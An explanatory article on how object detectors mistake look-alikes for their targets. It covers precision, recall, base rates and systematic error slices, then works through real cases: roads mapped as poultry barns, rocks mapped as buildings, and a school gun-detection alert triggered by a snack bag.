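# When object detectors mistake look-alikes for their targets

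## What is a look-alike failure, and when does it count as systematic?

Object detection is the branch of computer vision concerned with finding objects in images, such as faces in a crowd, ships in a satellite photograph, or barns in a county. A detector is a model that takes in an image and returns the location of each object it finds, as a box or an outline, with a score. Its target class is the kind of object its developers want it to find.

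A look-alike is an object outside the target class that shares some of the target's visible features. A look-alike failure occurs when the detector reports such an object as the target. A detector that mapped poultry barns from aerial photographs also reported stretches of road as barns, and a camera system at a Maryland school reported a student's snack bag as a gun. These errors tend to recur because the features that make one road resemble a barn appear on other roads too. An overall accuracy figure can barely reflect them.

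### From image to boxes

Most detectors are neural networks that learn from images in which people have marked the target objects. Training pushes the network to give high scores to the marked objects and low scores to everything else, which developers call background.

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, demonstrates the whole process on a small scale. He trained a small network to decide whether a 16-by-16-pixel window contained a simple drawn face, and it classified every test window correctly. He then ran it at every position in a larger scene with two faces and some clutter, which gave one score per position. Sixty windows scored above his threshold, the cut-off below which a detector discards its guesses. There were so many because a window a pixel or two off a face still contains most of that face. A last step kept the highest-scoring window in each cluster and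 deleted the others that overlapped it. Two boxes remained, one exactly on a face and the other a couple of pixels away.

Newer detectors find candidates in other ways. Some first pick out regions that seem likely to contain something and then classify each region. Others, such as the YOLO family, divide the image into a grid and predict boxes and scores for every cell in a single pass. The transformer-based detectors in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) predict a fixed set of potential boxes for the whole image. Where users need outlines, the network can score individual pixels, and an object's shape is made up of the pixels assigned to it.

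All these designs produce far more predictions than the user sees. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), detectors usually produce about 1,000 predictions per image, and the threshold removes most of them. Birchfield gives the example of a photograph of two cats and two remote controls. With the threshold at 0.7, a widely used detector reported only those four objects. At a lower threshold, it also reported a "couch" and a "bed", each with a score of about 0.54 and a box covering most of the picture.

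It is safer to read a detector's score as a measure of how well a region matches the patterns that training rewarded than as a probability. For example, a road that gets a score of 0.9 for "barn" does not have a 90% chance of being a barn.

### Checking the boxes

Suppose an evaluator runs a barn detector on an aerial photograph that contains ten long barns. To check one of the detector's boxes, the evaluator compares it with the box a person drew around the same barn. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

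Suppose the true box around the barn is 100 pixels long and 20 wide, an area of 2,000. A predicted box of the same size, shifted 20 pixels along the barn's length, shares 1,600 pixels with it. Together the two boxes cover 2,400, so the intersection over union is 0.67. If the predicted box is shifted 10 pixels to the side, the shared area is 1,000 and the combined area is 3,000, which gives 0.33. Evaluators often require at least 0.5, so the first box would pass and the second would fail, even though both are clearly on the barn.

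Suppose that, with a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports 12 boxes. Eight match barns, three lie on stretches of road and one lies on a row of parked trailers. Precision is the share of detections that are right, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of real targets the detector found, here 8 of the 10 barns, or 80%.

Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves eight boxes, six on barns and two on roads. Precision improves to 75% and recall drops to 60%. This trade-off is common. In *CAppleNet* (2026), raising the apple-inspection detector's threshold from 0.10 to 0.60 increased precision from 0.89 to 0.96 and cut recall from 0.92 to 0.80. Its developers chose 0.15 because, for their purpose, a missed feature was worse than an occasional false detection.

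In the barn example, two roads survive the higher threshold. They score higher than two of the real barns, so any threshold that removes the roads also removes those barns. Developers also tend to choose the threshold based on average performance. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025), for instance, used the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on a set of validation images. If such a set contains few roads, roads will have little influence on the choice.

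### Three errors that the totals mix together

Accepting a look-alike is easy to confuse with two other failures. A detector can miss an unusual member of the target class, such as a barn with a collapsed roof. It can also find an ordinary barn but draw its bounding box inaccurately.

In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected errors of all these kinds from four object detectors and one model that draws outlines. The models accepted look-alikes, such as dumpsters reported as trucks and red traffic signs reported as stop signs. They missed members in less typical states, such as closed umbrellas and open suitcases. They also drew some objects badly, such as beds whose outlines included the pets lying on them.

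Standard scoring does not distinguish these errors. It counts the box with an overlap of 0.33 as a false positive, just like a box on a road, and counts the barn beneath it as missed. A second box on a barn that already has one is also a false positive, and the lecture slides *10 ObjectDetection* (2025) list such duplicates as a common cause. At a precision of 67%, the false positives could therefore all be boxes on roads, or all be poorly placed or duplicate boxes on barns. The term "false alarm" is best kept for detections where no object of the target class is present.

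### What makes something a look-alike

A look-alike resembles the target in the features that the detector uses, and a person may not see the resemblance. Birchfield ran an older face detector, which compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, on a photograph of the Apollo 11 crew. It found all three astronauts' faces and a fourth "face" in the fabric of Buzz Aldrin's sleeve. Few people would mistake a sleeve for a face, but creased cloth can have light and dark areas in roughly the same places as a face. A newer neural detector found only the three real faces in the same photograph.

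A detector with a fixed list of classes also has no way to report "something else". It must either ignore an object of an unlisted kind or give it one of the listed labels, and *Distance to Class Prototypes* (2026) notes that it may assign that label confidently. Montoya and colleagues measured how often each happens with out-of-distribution objects, whose kinds the training data did not cover. They called these objects "near" if they were similar in kind and appearance to a known class, as a fox is to a dog, and "far" if they were not. The detectors more often mistook near objects for known ones and more often overlooked far ones. Some look-alikes are not new to the detector, however. Roads, for example, may well have been in the background of its training images.

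The boundary of the target class can be unclear. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), human annotators disagreed about whether some vehicles in a well-known driving dataset were cars or vans. Someone has to write down a definition of "car" before a van reported as a car can be counted as a false alarm, whereas a road reported as a barn is clearly one.

Natural look-alikes also differ from adversarial examples, which are images or objects that someone has altered to fool a model. An attacker may make small, calculated changes to the pixels, or print a pattern on a sticker, to raise or lower a score. The result need not resemble the target to a human eye. A natural look-alike, such as a road, appears in ordinary images without an attacker's involvement. Decoys such as inflatable tanks fall somewhere between the two, because they are meant to deceive but are real objects that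 share visible features with the target.

### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

Ten barns is a lot for one photograph. Suppose a better version of the detector searches a whole county, divided into 1,000,000 image patches, of which 1,000 contain a barn. It finds 95% of the barns and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the patches without a barn.

The detector therefore reports 950 real barns. It is correct on 99.9% of the 999,000 patches without barns, but the remaining 0.1% produce 999 false alarms. Only 950 of its 1,949 detections are right, so its precision is about 49%.

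The cause is the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything the detector examines. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

At the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be 99% if one patch in ten contained a barn, but about 9% if one in 10,000 did. Testing a detector on images full of targets can therefore make it seem far more reliable than it will be in a search for something rare.

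### When an error is systematic

The false-alarm rate of 0.1% is an average over fields, woods, houses, water and roads. Suppose 500 of the 999 false alarms come from only 2,000 patches of road.

| Patches without a barn | Number | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2,000 | 500 | 25% |
| Everything else | 997,000 | 499 | about 0.05% |
| All | 999,000 | 999 | 0.1% |

The detector is wrong on one road patch in four, about 500 times its error rate elsewhere. This can't be seen from the average error rate, because roads make up only 0.2% of the patches.

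*AtomEx* (2026) measured a similar pattern in simplified stand-ins for an image classifier, not in a detector. The stand-in for the class "beagle" wrongly accepted about 7% of images from similar classes, and the one for "school bus" accepted about 13%. The rate for all other images outside the class was 0.2%.

Because the errors are concentrated in this way, the same detector can be much less precise in another place. If a neighbouring county had the same number of barns but 20,000 patches of road, and the error rates in the table held there, the detector would raise about 5,500 false alarms and its precision would fall to about 15%.

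Checking twice may also leave most systematic errors in place. Suppose the county accepts only barns that the detector reports in two photographs from different years. If the 499 scattered false alarms are independent of each other, fewer than one should recur. But the roads are still there in the second photograph and look much the same, so most of the 500 false alarms they cause could recur. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes the same contrast for faulty numbers in data mined from scientific papers. A majority vote among independent sources removes a random error, but a systematic error repeats across sources and can even become the majority.

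Researchers call a group of examples that share an attribute a slice. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) defines an error attribute as one for which a model's error rate is much higher on examples with the attribute than on examples without it. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires the slice to be coherent, meaning that it matches a concept a person can understand. Its example is a bird classifier that reports birds in empty skies. The requirement matters because anyone can create a group with a 100% error rate by collecting a model's errors. A coherent description such as "patches of road" can be applied to new photographs before anyone knows where the detector will go wrong.

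There is less agreement on how much higher the error rate must be. In their experiments on classifiers, both Liu and colleagues and Eyuboglu and colleagues required a gap of ten percentage points in accuracy. That would be a poor rule for rare targets. Under it, a kind of scene with a false-alarm rate of 2% would not count as systematic, yet 50,000 such patches would produce 1,000 false alarms, as many as the whole county did before. For searches like this one, the number of false alarms and the ratio between the error rates are both more informative than the gap.

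A high error rate in a small group may be due to chance. Suppose an analyst sorts part of the background into 500 kinds of scene, with 20 patches in each. If the detector raises false alarms on 0.05% of patches, each kind has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. A single false alarm in 20 patches is a 5% error rate, so about five kinds would show a rate of 5% or more by chance. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to filter out such noise by prioritizing groups whose members resemble one another and are wrong in the same way, and by marking down very small groups.

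Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that a high error rate in a subgroup does not prove a systematic failure. They ask whether errors become more likely as examples fit the subgroup's description more closely. For a barn detector, that would mean more false alarms on long, pale, straight roads than on roads that only faintly resemble a roof. In their data, errors on dumpsters that look like trucks showed this pattern. Errors on very distant cars followed no consistent trend, and there were too few examples of cars largely hidden by trees to decide.

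## Which roads, bridges and other objects have been mistaken for buildings in aerial images?

The barn counts so far were hypothetical, but a real detector has made the same mistake. In *Mapping industrial poultry operations at scale with deep learning and aerial imagery*, Robinson, Chugg and colleagues (2021) searched aerial photographs of the continental United States for poultry barns. Their detector marked about 7.1 million objects. Simple rules about size, shape and mapped roads removed 95% of them, but some of the remaining objects were roads.

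### Learning from one peninsula

Robinson and colleagues wanted to find large livestock farms because they can pollute water and air, and the US Government Accountability Office had found that the Environmental Protection Agency did not know how many of them held permits. Specialist labellers needed about 90 seconds to search each square kilometre by eye, so the team estimated that searching the country's farmland this way would take about 100,000 hours.

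The study started from 6,013 barn outlines that the US Geological Survey had published for the Delmarva Peninsula, which Delaware, Maryland and Virginia share. The 5,280 barns in the northern three quarters of the peninsula were used for training, and the 733 in the southern quarter for testing. Each pixel in the photographs covers about one metre of ground.

The detector was a U-Net, a neural network that scores each pixel. Software joined touching pixels that scored above a threshold, so that each barn became one object.

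Barns covered only 13 of the 14,091 square kilometres in the training area, or about 0.1%. To show the network barns more often, the researchers tried skipping 5%, 10% and 50% of the training patches that contained none. Balancing barns and background would have meant skipping about 99.9% of these patches, so every version still learned mostly from background.

The researchers also worried that barns elsewhere would look different for reasons that had little to do with the buildings. Most barns on the peninsula run east to west because farmers turn the long side towards the prevailing wind for ventilation, but the wind blows from other directions in other states. The researchers therefore rotated the training images at random. They also added photographs of the same places dating back to 2010, which showed the barns in different seasons and light.

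### What the scores count

The main results are measured per barn rather than per pixel. A detected object counted as correct only if its intersection over union with a labelled barn was more than 50%, so the false positives can include badly outlined barns as well as roads.

In one side experiment, the researchers rotated the test images and counted the barn pixels that the detectors found. Detectors trained on rotated images found 22 percentage points more of those pixels, on average, than those trained without rotation.

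The table gives the main results for three of the nine versions that the researchers compared, before and after they applied their filter.

| Training photographs | Empty patches skipped | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several years | 5% | 27.4% | 87.1% | 97.3% | 94.7% |
| Several years | 50% | 48.9% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 93.1% |
| One year | 5% | 8.6% | 68.5% | 98.1% | 93.7% |

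Even the version in the middle row, which had the highest precision of the nine, was wrong about more than half of the objects it marked before filtering. The test area had 733 barns, so that version's percentages correspond to roughly 704 barns found and 736 false positives. Filtering reduced these to about 683 barns and 59 false positives. Across the nine versions, filtering on average raised precision by 52 percentage points and lowered recall by 3.

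The researchers ranked the versions by the F2 score, which is like the F1 score but gives more weight to recall. They reasoned that a later step can remove a false alarm but can't restore a barn that the network missed. The version in the first row had the highest F2 score.

Photographs from several years usually reduced false alarms, as the first and last rows show. More empty land in the training data did not have this effect. Surprisingly, the versions trained on more of it mostly had lower precision before filtering. Each setting has only one result, so chance may explain part of this.

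### Three rules for telling barns from roads

To apply the filter, software draws the smallest rectangle that encloses each object, at whatever angle fits best, and measures it. It also looks up the object's position in OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. An object stays on the barn map if it meets three conditions:

- Its area is between 525 and 8,106 square metres.
- Its length is between 3.4 and 20.49 times its width.
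- It does not overlap a mapped road.

The limits on area and shape are the smallest and largest values among the labelled barns on the peninsula. Robinson and colleagues expected these limits to hold elsewhere because a few large companies control most US poultry production and contractually require farms to build barns to fixed standards.

A whole road would fail the shape test because it may be hundreds of times longer than it is wide, but the detector often marked only a section. A section 10 metres wide and 100 metres long has an area of 1,000 square metres and a length-to-width ratio of 10, both well within the limits. Only the third rule can remove such a section, and only if volunteers have mapped the road in the right place.

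The same rules can discard real barns. A barn measuring 20 by 60 metres is too square, and one measuring 10 by 50 metres is too small. If the detector wrongly fills a 15-metre gap between two acceptable barns, each 150 metres long and 15 metres wide, they become a single object of 150 by 45 metres, whose length-to-width ratio of 3.3 is too low. A barn can also fail the third test if a mapped farm track touches its outline, or if the map shows a nearby road a few metres out of place.

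The limits and the average recall loss of three percentage points come from the same peninsula. The loss could be larger in a region where farmers build smaller or squarer barns.

### Roads in South Dakota, bare ground in Wyoming

For the national map, the researchers used the version of the detector in the first row of the table. It marked 7,108,719 objects across the country. The filter kept 360,857 of them, or about 5%, compared with about 30% in the test area on the peninsula.

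The detector was therefore probably much less precise in the rest of the country. If the filter removed every false alarm and no real barns, then 5% of the original detections were barns, compared with 27% on the peninsula. Poultry barns are rarer in most of the country, which by itself lowers precision. The detector was also applied to landscapes unlike those in its training data. In towns, its false alarms were often along roads and on white buildings.

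Roads were still the most common error after filtering. Examples include straight white roads in rural South Dakota and dirt roads in Utah. The filter missed some roads because OpenStreetMap lacked them, and others because the map and the photograph did not line up. Railways caused errors too, since the filter used no railway map.

In Wyoming, the detector mistook two patches of bare ground for poultry barns. The patches were positioned like a pair of barns on a farm, and the researchers noticed that most other false detections away from roads were also in arrangements that a real farm could have. The network may have learned to use the spacing of neighbouring barns as a clue, but the study did not test this.

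The researchers checked the filtered map in ten farming counties in California, where the landscape is very different from the peninsula's. In an earlier project, another detector had picked out possible livestock farms there and trained students had checked them, producing 8,869 areas labelled as empty or with a type of farm. Within those areas, 83% of the predicted barns were at a poultry farm, and the map included 87% of the known poultry farms.

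This test was more lenient than the one on the peninsula. A prediction counted as correct if it lay within 100 metres of a known poultry farm, so a false alarm on the farm's access road could count as correct. The 83% precision also excludes predictions outside the labelled areas, which made up roughly three quarters of the total. If all of them were false, precision would be 19%.

The researchers looked at some of these predictions and found false alarms in the desert around San Diego, but also apparent poultry farms that the students had never labelled. If half of the unchecked predictions were correct, for example, precision would be about 57%.

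Even with these errors, the map filled gaps in official statistics. The US Census of Agriculture listed no poultry operations with more than 400 birds in Sussex County, Delaware, or Robeson County, North Carolina. The detector marked thousands of barns in each county, and the researchers confirmed from the photographs that the barns were there.

### Highways as runways, and a bridge as mussel rafts

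Roads can resemble other long structures too, especially when an image is enlarged or shrunk. Van Etten (2018), in *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks*, first trained a single detector to find cars, boats, aeroplanes and airports. The training images showed areas 125 to 200 metres across for vehicles and 5,000 metres across for airports. The detector reported highways as runways.

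A highway can look like a runway when the two are shown at different scales. The detector worked on images 416 pixels wide. In an image covering 5,000 metres, a runway 45 metres wide is about four pixels across. In an image covering 1,500 metres, one of the scales at which Van Etten found the errors, a highway 14 metres wide is also about four pixels across. Both therefore appear as thin, pale strips of about the same width.

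People who work with satellite images know how much ground each pixel covers, so they can use real size to distinguish objects that look alike. Van Etten considered deleting any "airport" only 50 metres long, but instead trained two detectors. One searched small areas for vehicles and the other large areas for airports. The second search added almost nothing to the running time, because it needed only about 1% as many images.

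Van Etten described the results as far better but did not count the false runways before and after the change. All the models remained poor at finding airports, probably because they were trained on only 37 labelled examples. Only ten more were used for testing, so the study is better evidence that the confusion occurs than of how often it occurs.

Mussel farmers in Galicia, in north-western Spain, grow their stock on wooden rafts about 20 metres square. In *Automatic Census of Mussel Platforms Using Sentinel 2 Images*, Martín-Rodríguez, Isasi-de-Vicente and Fernández-Barciela (2022) set out to count the rafts from space. Their detector mistook a bridge in the Noia estuary and two old stone structures beside it for rafts. Size also helped to correct this mistake.

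This detector had no information about shape when it mistook a bridge for a raft, an error a person would be unlikely to make. It was a small neural network that judged each pixel separately, from its brightness in ten bands of visible and infrared light. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 10 metres, so a raft is only two or three pixels wide. The network was trained on 6,488 pixels of raft and 6,488 of water, but none of bridges, so it had little basis for distinguishing one structure standing in water from another.

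The network misclassified less than 2% of the test pixels. Like the training pixels, these were all either raft or water, so the error rate did not reflect the problem with bridges.

Martín-Rodríguez and colleagues then joined neighbouring raft pixels into objects and discarded those that were too large, too irregular or had holes in them. This removed errors such as the bridge. In their final tests, about 8.5% of detections were still false and the system missed 0.8% of the rafts. The size rule suits this case because a bridge is far larger than a raft, but it is less useful for barns because a section of road can be as large as a barn.

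### What Facebook's random samples missed

Such narrow limits don't work for mapping all buildings. Huts, apartment blocks and warehouses differ greatly in size and shape, so a rule that removes every rock or stretch of road would also remove many buildings.

Facebook was among the first to try mapping buildings across whole countries, which it did to estimate where people live. In *Building Detection from Satellite Images on a Global Scale*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017) first searched satellite images for straight edges, which let them exclude half of the land. A neural network then classified small windows from the rest, about 2% of which contained a building. The first step would also have kept many roads and field boundaries, because they have straight edges too, but the researchers did not list the objects that their network mistook for buildings.

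On a random sample of windows from around the world, the network had a precision of 90% and a recall of 89%. Zhang and colleagues warned that such figures did not account for systematic errors caused by differences in image quality. Cloudy regions, for example, had fewer clear photographs. Poor images were also rare in the training data, which the team had mostly sampled at random.

Random testing has the same weakness. If a cloudy district contains 0.2% of a country's windows, a random sample of 1,000 will include about two from that district. Even if both are false alarms, nobody may realise that the whole district is full of them.

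The Facebook researchers found these areas by laying their results over Google Earth and looking for places that seemed wrong. They also compared their maps with other datasets where good ones existed. For very noisy images, they trained a second network to clean them up before detection. They still considered finding systematic errors with less manual work an open problem.

The maps were worth inspecting because the detector's performance varied by country. A detector trained only on images from Tanzania did much worse elsewhere. One trained on many countries did better, even in Tanzania, but remained weak in some places, so the researchers trained it further on images from a handful of countries where they wanted it to improve.

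With the new detector, precision and recall on the validation images rose by 20 to 40%, and nothing in the training or validation results suggested a problem. But when the researchers looked at maps of whole countries, they saw more systematic false alarms in some countries.

### Rocks, trees and glaciers

Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues at Google (2021) reported in *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* that their detector could confuse rocks and vegetation with buildings. They trained the detector, a U-Net, on about 100,000 images from across Africa, with 1.67 million labelled buildings. They used it to create the first version of Open Buildings, a public dataset of 516 million building outlines.

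The resemblance causes detectors both to mistake other objects for buildings and to miss real ones. In deserts and some rural areas, houses built with natural materials can blend into the ground around them.

Under the labelling instructions, labellers had to rely on the surroundings to tell buildings from look-alikes. A round thatched roof can look like a tree from above, so they had to look for paths, clearings and shadows. They also had to distinguish buildings from walled enclosures, where a shadow inside the walls meant there was no roof.

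Sirko and colleagues chose 47 test regions with a mix of towns, villages, cities and refugee settlements, because most places in Africa have no buildings and a random set of images would have been largely empty. This was a reasonable way to measure how well the detector outlined buildings, but it left out much of the empty land where the detector could mistake a rock for a building.

A second evaluation set partly filled that gap. It contained 0.9 million images left over from Google Maps' quality checks, each centred on something a detector had reported as a building. A person decided whether a building was there. In about one in eight images, or more than 100,000 in total, the object was something else, such as a rock or a plant.

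Every image in this set began with a detection, so the set could be used to measure precision but not recall. The detections also came from more than one model, so the one-in-eight figure is not the error rate of Open Buildings. The set was useful because it contained many confusing objects from across the continent.

Google used these images to set different thresholds for different regions. It divided the map into large cells and estimated, for each one, the score above which 80%, 85% or 90% of detections would be correct. The threshold had to be higher where rocks often received high scores. The researchers did not know how many real buildings each threshold would remove.

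The cells are also large, averaging about 330,000 square kilometres, which is more than the area of Italy. A threshold that gives 90% precision across a whole cell can still leave a rocky hillside covered in false buildings if there are enough correct detections in towns elsewhere in the cell.

Gonzales compared Google's and Microsoft's building maps in 2023, using only the Google buildings that met the 90% threshold. He noted that false detections were a particular concern where natural building materials were common.

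When Google had several images of the same place, it also removed some detections that appeared in one image but not in another. This should help with clouds, but less with rocks, because rocks stay in place between images, as the roads did in the county example.

The current version of Google's *Open Buildings*, from 2023, contains 1.8 billion building detections in Africa, South and South-East Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. Google reports better accuracy than in earlier versions but warns that rocks and vegetation can still be mistaken for buildings, and one of its examples shows buildings falsely detected on a glacier. It advises anyone adding the buildings to OpenStreetMap to remove those below the 90% threshold first and have a person review the rest.

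### A filter based on land cover

The largest recent map, *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), draws on several of these projects. It combines existing maps with new detections to outline 2.75 billion buildings worldwide. Its detector used images with pixels about three metres wide, much coarser than Google's.

Zhu and colleagues trained their model on 92 built-up areas, plus 15 areas of ocean, forest, desert, mountains and similar terrain to teach it what buildings do not look like. The model still reported buildings in clouds, snow, water and forest. They attributed these errors to training data that did not cover enough kinds of land and to differences in image quality between regions.

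They removed these errors with a land-cover map called WorldCover, which marks each piece of land as built-up, forest, water and so on. They enlarged the built-up areas using a 250-metre window to leave a margin, then deleted every detected building outside them. Unlike the barn filter, which checked each object's shape, this filter checks only location, so it removes a snowfield far from any town whatever shape the detector gave it.

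The filter also deletes isolated buildings, such as a cabin in a forest, if WorldCover shows no built-up land nearby. It can't remove look-alikes inside towns, such as car parks or containers. The researchers did not report how many false alarms the filter removed or how many real buildings it deleted.

The filter also applied to only a small part of the final map. According to Zhu and colleagues, their own detector supplied about 0.14 billion of the 2.75 billion buildings, or 5%. Google's Open Buildings supplied 1.62 billion, OpenStreetMap 0.49 billion and Microsoft 0.43 billion. In Africa and South America, they used Google's map as the base and kept all its buildings, so any rock still mapped as a building there would have ended up in the new map.

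The map's accuracy tests provide little evidence of how often glaciers or desert outcrops were mistaken for buildings, because the tests covered 28 cities, where such features are rare. The cities were on five continents, but none were in Africa because reliable reference data was lacking there. In the European test cities, the map had 19% more buildings than the official records, but this could be because it split large buildings into several pieces or because the records were incomplete.

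### Microsoft's error rates by region

Microsoft has published the most direct figures on false buildings. In 2022, it released 777 million building outlines from many parts of the world, along with an estimate of how many were false. An OpenStreetMap contributor, raphaelmirc (2022), in *edificios disponiblizados pela microsof para o mapeamento no Brasil*, reproduced the company's documentation, which includes these figures:

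| Region | Outlines checked | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Central Asia | 3,000 | 2.2% |
| Caribbean | 3,000 | 1.8% |
| Middle East | 7,000 | 1.8% |
| South America | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| Europe | 5,000 | 1.4% |
| South Asia | 7,000 | 1.4% |
| Africa | 5,000 | 1.1% |
| Mexico | 2,000 | 0.1% |

Microsoft calls these figures false positive rates, but they are the share of reported buildings that were not buildings. They are not comparable to the false-alarm rate in the barn calculations, which was the share of places without barns that were reported as barns.

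About 1.5% of the 37,000 outlines checked were false. If that rate held for all 777 million outlines in the dataset, nearly 12 million of them would be false buildings. Comparisons between regions require caution, because Mexico's rate is based on about two false outlines, compared with about 66 for Central Asia.

In the same documentation, precision on images with labelled buildings ranged from 92.2% in the Caribbean to 97.2% in Central Asia. For Africa it was 94.4%, so 5.6% of detections were wrong, five times the share in the table. This is most likely because the precision test also counted badly drawn outlines of real buildings as errors. The regions also rank differently on the two measures. Central Asia had the highest precision but also the highest share of false buildings.

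Neither measure shows where the false buildings are or which objects were mistaken for buildings. Microsoft checked randomly chosen outlines, so its figures have the weakness the Facebook researchers described. A rate of 1.4% in Europe could mean a few errors everywhere or large clusters on particular mountains.

The figures also describe an older dataset. The collection had grown to 1.4 billion records by January 2026, according to *Microsoft's 2026 Global ML Building Footprints* (2026). Newer releases include a confidence score for each building, according to the World Bank's *Microsoft Building Footprints (MBF)* page, so users can set their own threshold, which was not possible when Gonzales made his comparison.

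### What happens when two maps disagree

Independent audits have mostly examined how well these maps agree with others. *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (Okyere, Lu and Brunn, 2025) compared Google's and Microsoft's building data with OpenStreetMap in Accra, Nairobi, Caracas, Berlin and Houston, measuring the overlap of outlines, how closely their positions matched and the completeness of each map. The maps agreed strongly in Berlin and Houston, but there appeared to be gaps in Accra and Caracas.

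Such comparisons help planners who need to know whether a neighbourhood is missing from the map, but they are less useful for finding look-alikes. When Google reports a building in Accra that OpenStreetMap lacks, the detector may have mistaken a rock for a roof, or volunteers may not have mapped the house yet. To find out which, someone has to look at the image, as Google's evaluators did 0.9 million times, and write down what the object was.

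## What happens when police or tax officials act on a look-alike?

A mistaken detection has more immediate consequences when it concerns a particular person and officials act on it than when it puts a false building on a map, where it can stay for years without harming anyone. In Maryland in 2025, police pointed guns at a student after a camera system mistook his bag of crisps for a firearm. In France, tax officials used software to look for undeclared swimming pools, and it reportedly also flagged tarpaulins and solar panels.

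### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

In 2023, Baltimore County's public schools introduced Omnilert, a gun-detection system from a Virginia company of the same name. It searches footage from the schools' existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff review each alert, then validate or cancel it, and notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

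On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were outside Kenwood High School after football practice, waiting for a ride home. The district gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, a school safety manager and a county police liaison review the alert and cancel it. |
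| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation. Allen had finished his crisps and put the bag in his pocket by then, according to his account in The Baltimore Banner. He said officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only the bag. In an interview that ABC17 News quoted, he recalled seeing about eight police cars and wondering whether he was about to die.

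All four students sued in November 2026. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes their complaint, which alleges that eight officers arrived, then handcuffed and searched the whole group. After the officers found no weapons, one allegedly said, "It's the Omnilert."

### Why the software raised the alert

Omnilert's spokesman blamed unusual lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education put more emphasis on his hand. Its report on the incident, quoted in The Baltimore Banner, attributed the alert to the hand's movement, position and angle. Allen was holding something that extended slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports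 that the inspector general also mentioned the object's reflective properties.

These explanations overlap, but they suggest different remedies. If the shiny bag was the main cause, the company could train the software on more snack bags. If the hand was the main cause, a phone or wallet held at the same angle might also trigger an alert. A single image isn't enough to determine which feature mattered most.

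The complaint alleges that the software reported a gun with 90% confidence. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a press release from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, describes this as a 90% probability that there was a gun on campus. Even if the number is correct, a detector's score should not be read as a probability.

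Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias and noted that the software does not consider race or gender. Such software could still make more errors for some groups than others, for example if skin tone affects the contrast between a hand and a dark object. Testing for this would require comparing false alarms across groups of students recorded in similar conditions.

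### How a cancelled alert reached the police

Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the image before forwarding the alert to the school district, according to Matthews. The students' lawyers say these reviewers missed the error. However, the company's policy is to forward anything that could be a firearm, so a reviewer could have had doubts about the image and still forwarded it.

The district's own review worked. Within two minutes, three people had looked at the alert and concluded that there was no gun. The system then sent a second text message saying the alert had been cancelled.

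The principal did not notice that message. She opened the link in the original text, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

She told the inspector general that she had tried to contact safety staff, but the complaint alleges that she did nothing to check whether the alert was still active before sending it to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to other police. It also alleges that the officers who responded did not look closely at the image.

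These events began with the software's mistake and continued after it was corrected. The district's procedure required no police action on a cancelled alert, but in practice anyone who had received the original alert could still report it to the police. Fifteen people had received it, five from the school system and ten from the police department.

The inspector general warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once police become involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The report recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and holding training twice a year. It also advised staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

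The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025. Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but the district supplied no attendance records to confirm this.

The students' lawyers propose a more direct fix on their case page, *Omnilert* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law). Cancellations would appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending officers. This could have worked at Kenwood even if the principal had missed the text message, provided the precinct knew the report came from Omnilert.

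In November 2025, another Omnilert alert led to a police search at Parkville High School in the same county. A police supervisor requested the search "out of an abundance of caution", according to the principal's message in a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduced. Staff moved students to a safe area until police gave the all-clear.

### What the students want from the court

The students filed their case in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County on 17 November 2026. They are suing Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. Their claims include unreasonable search, false imprisonment and negligence.

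They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Under such an order, the county and its schools could use the system again even if it made as many visual errors as before.

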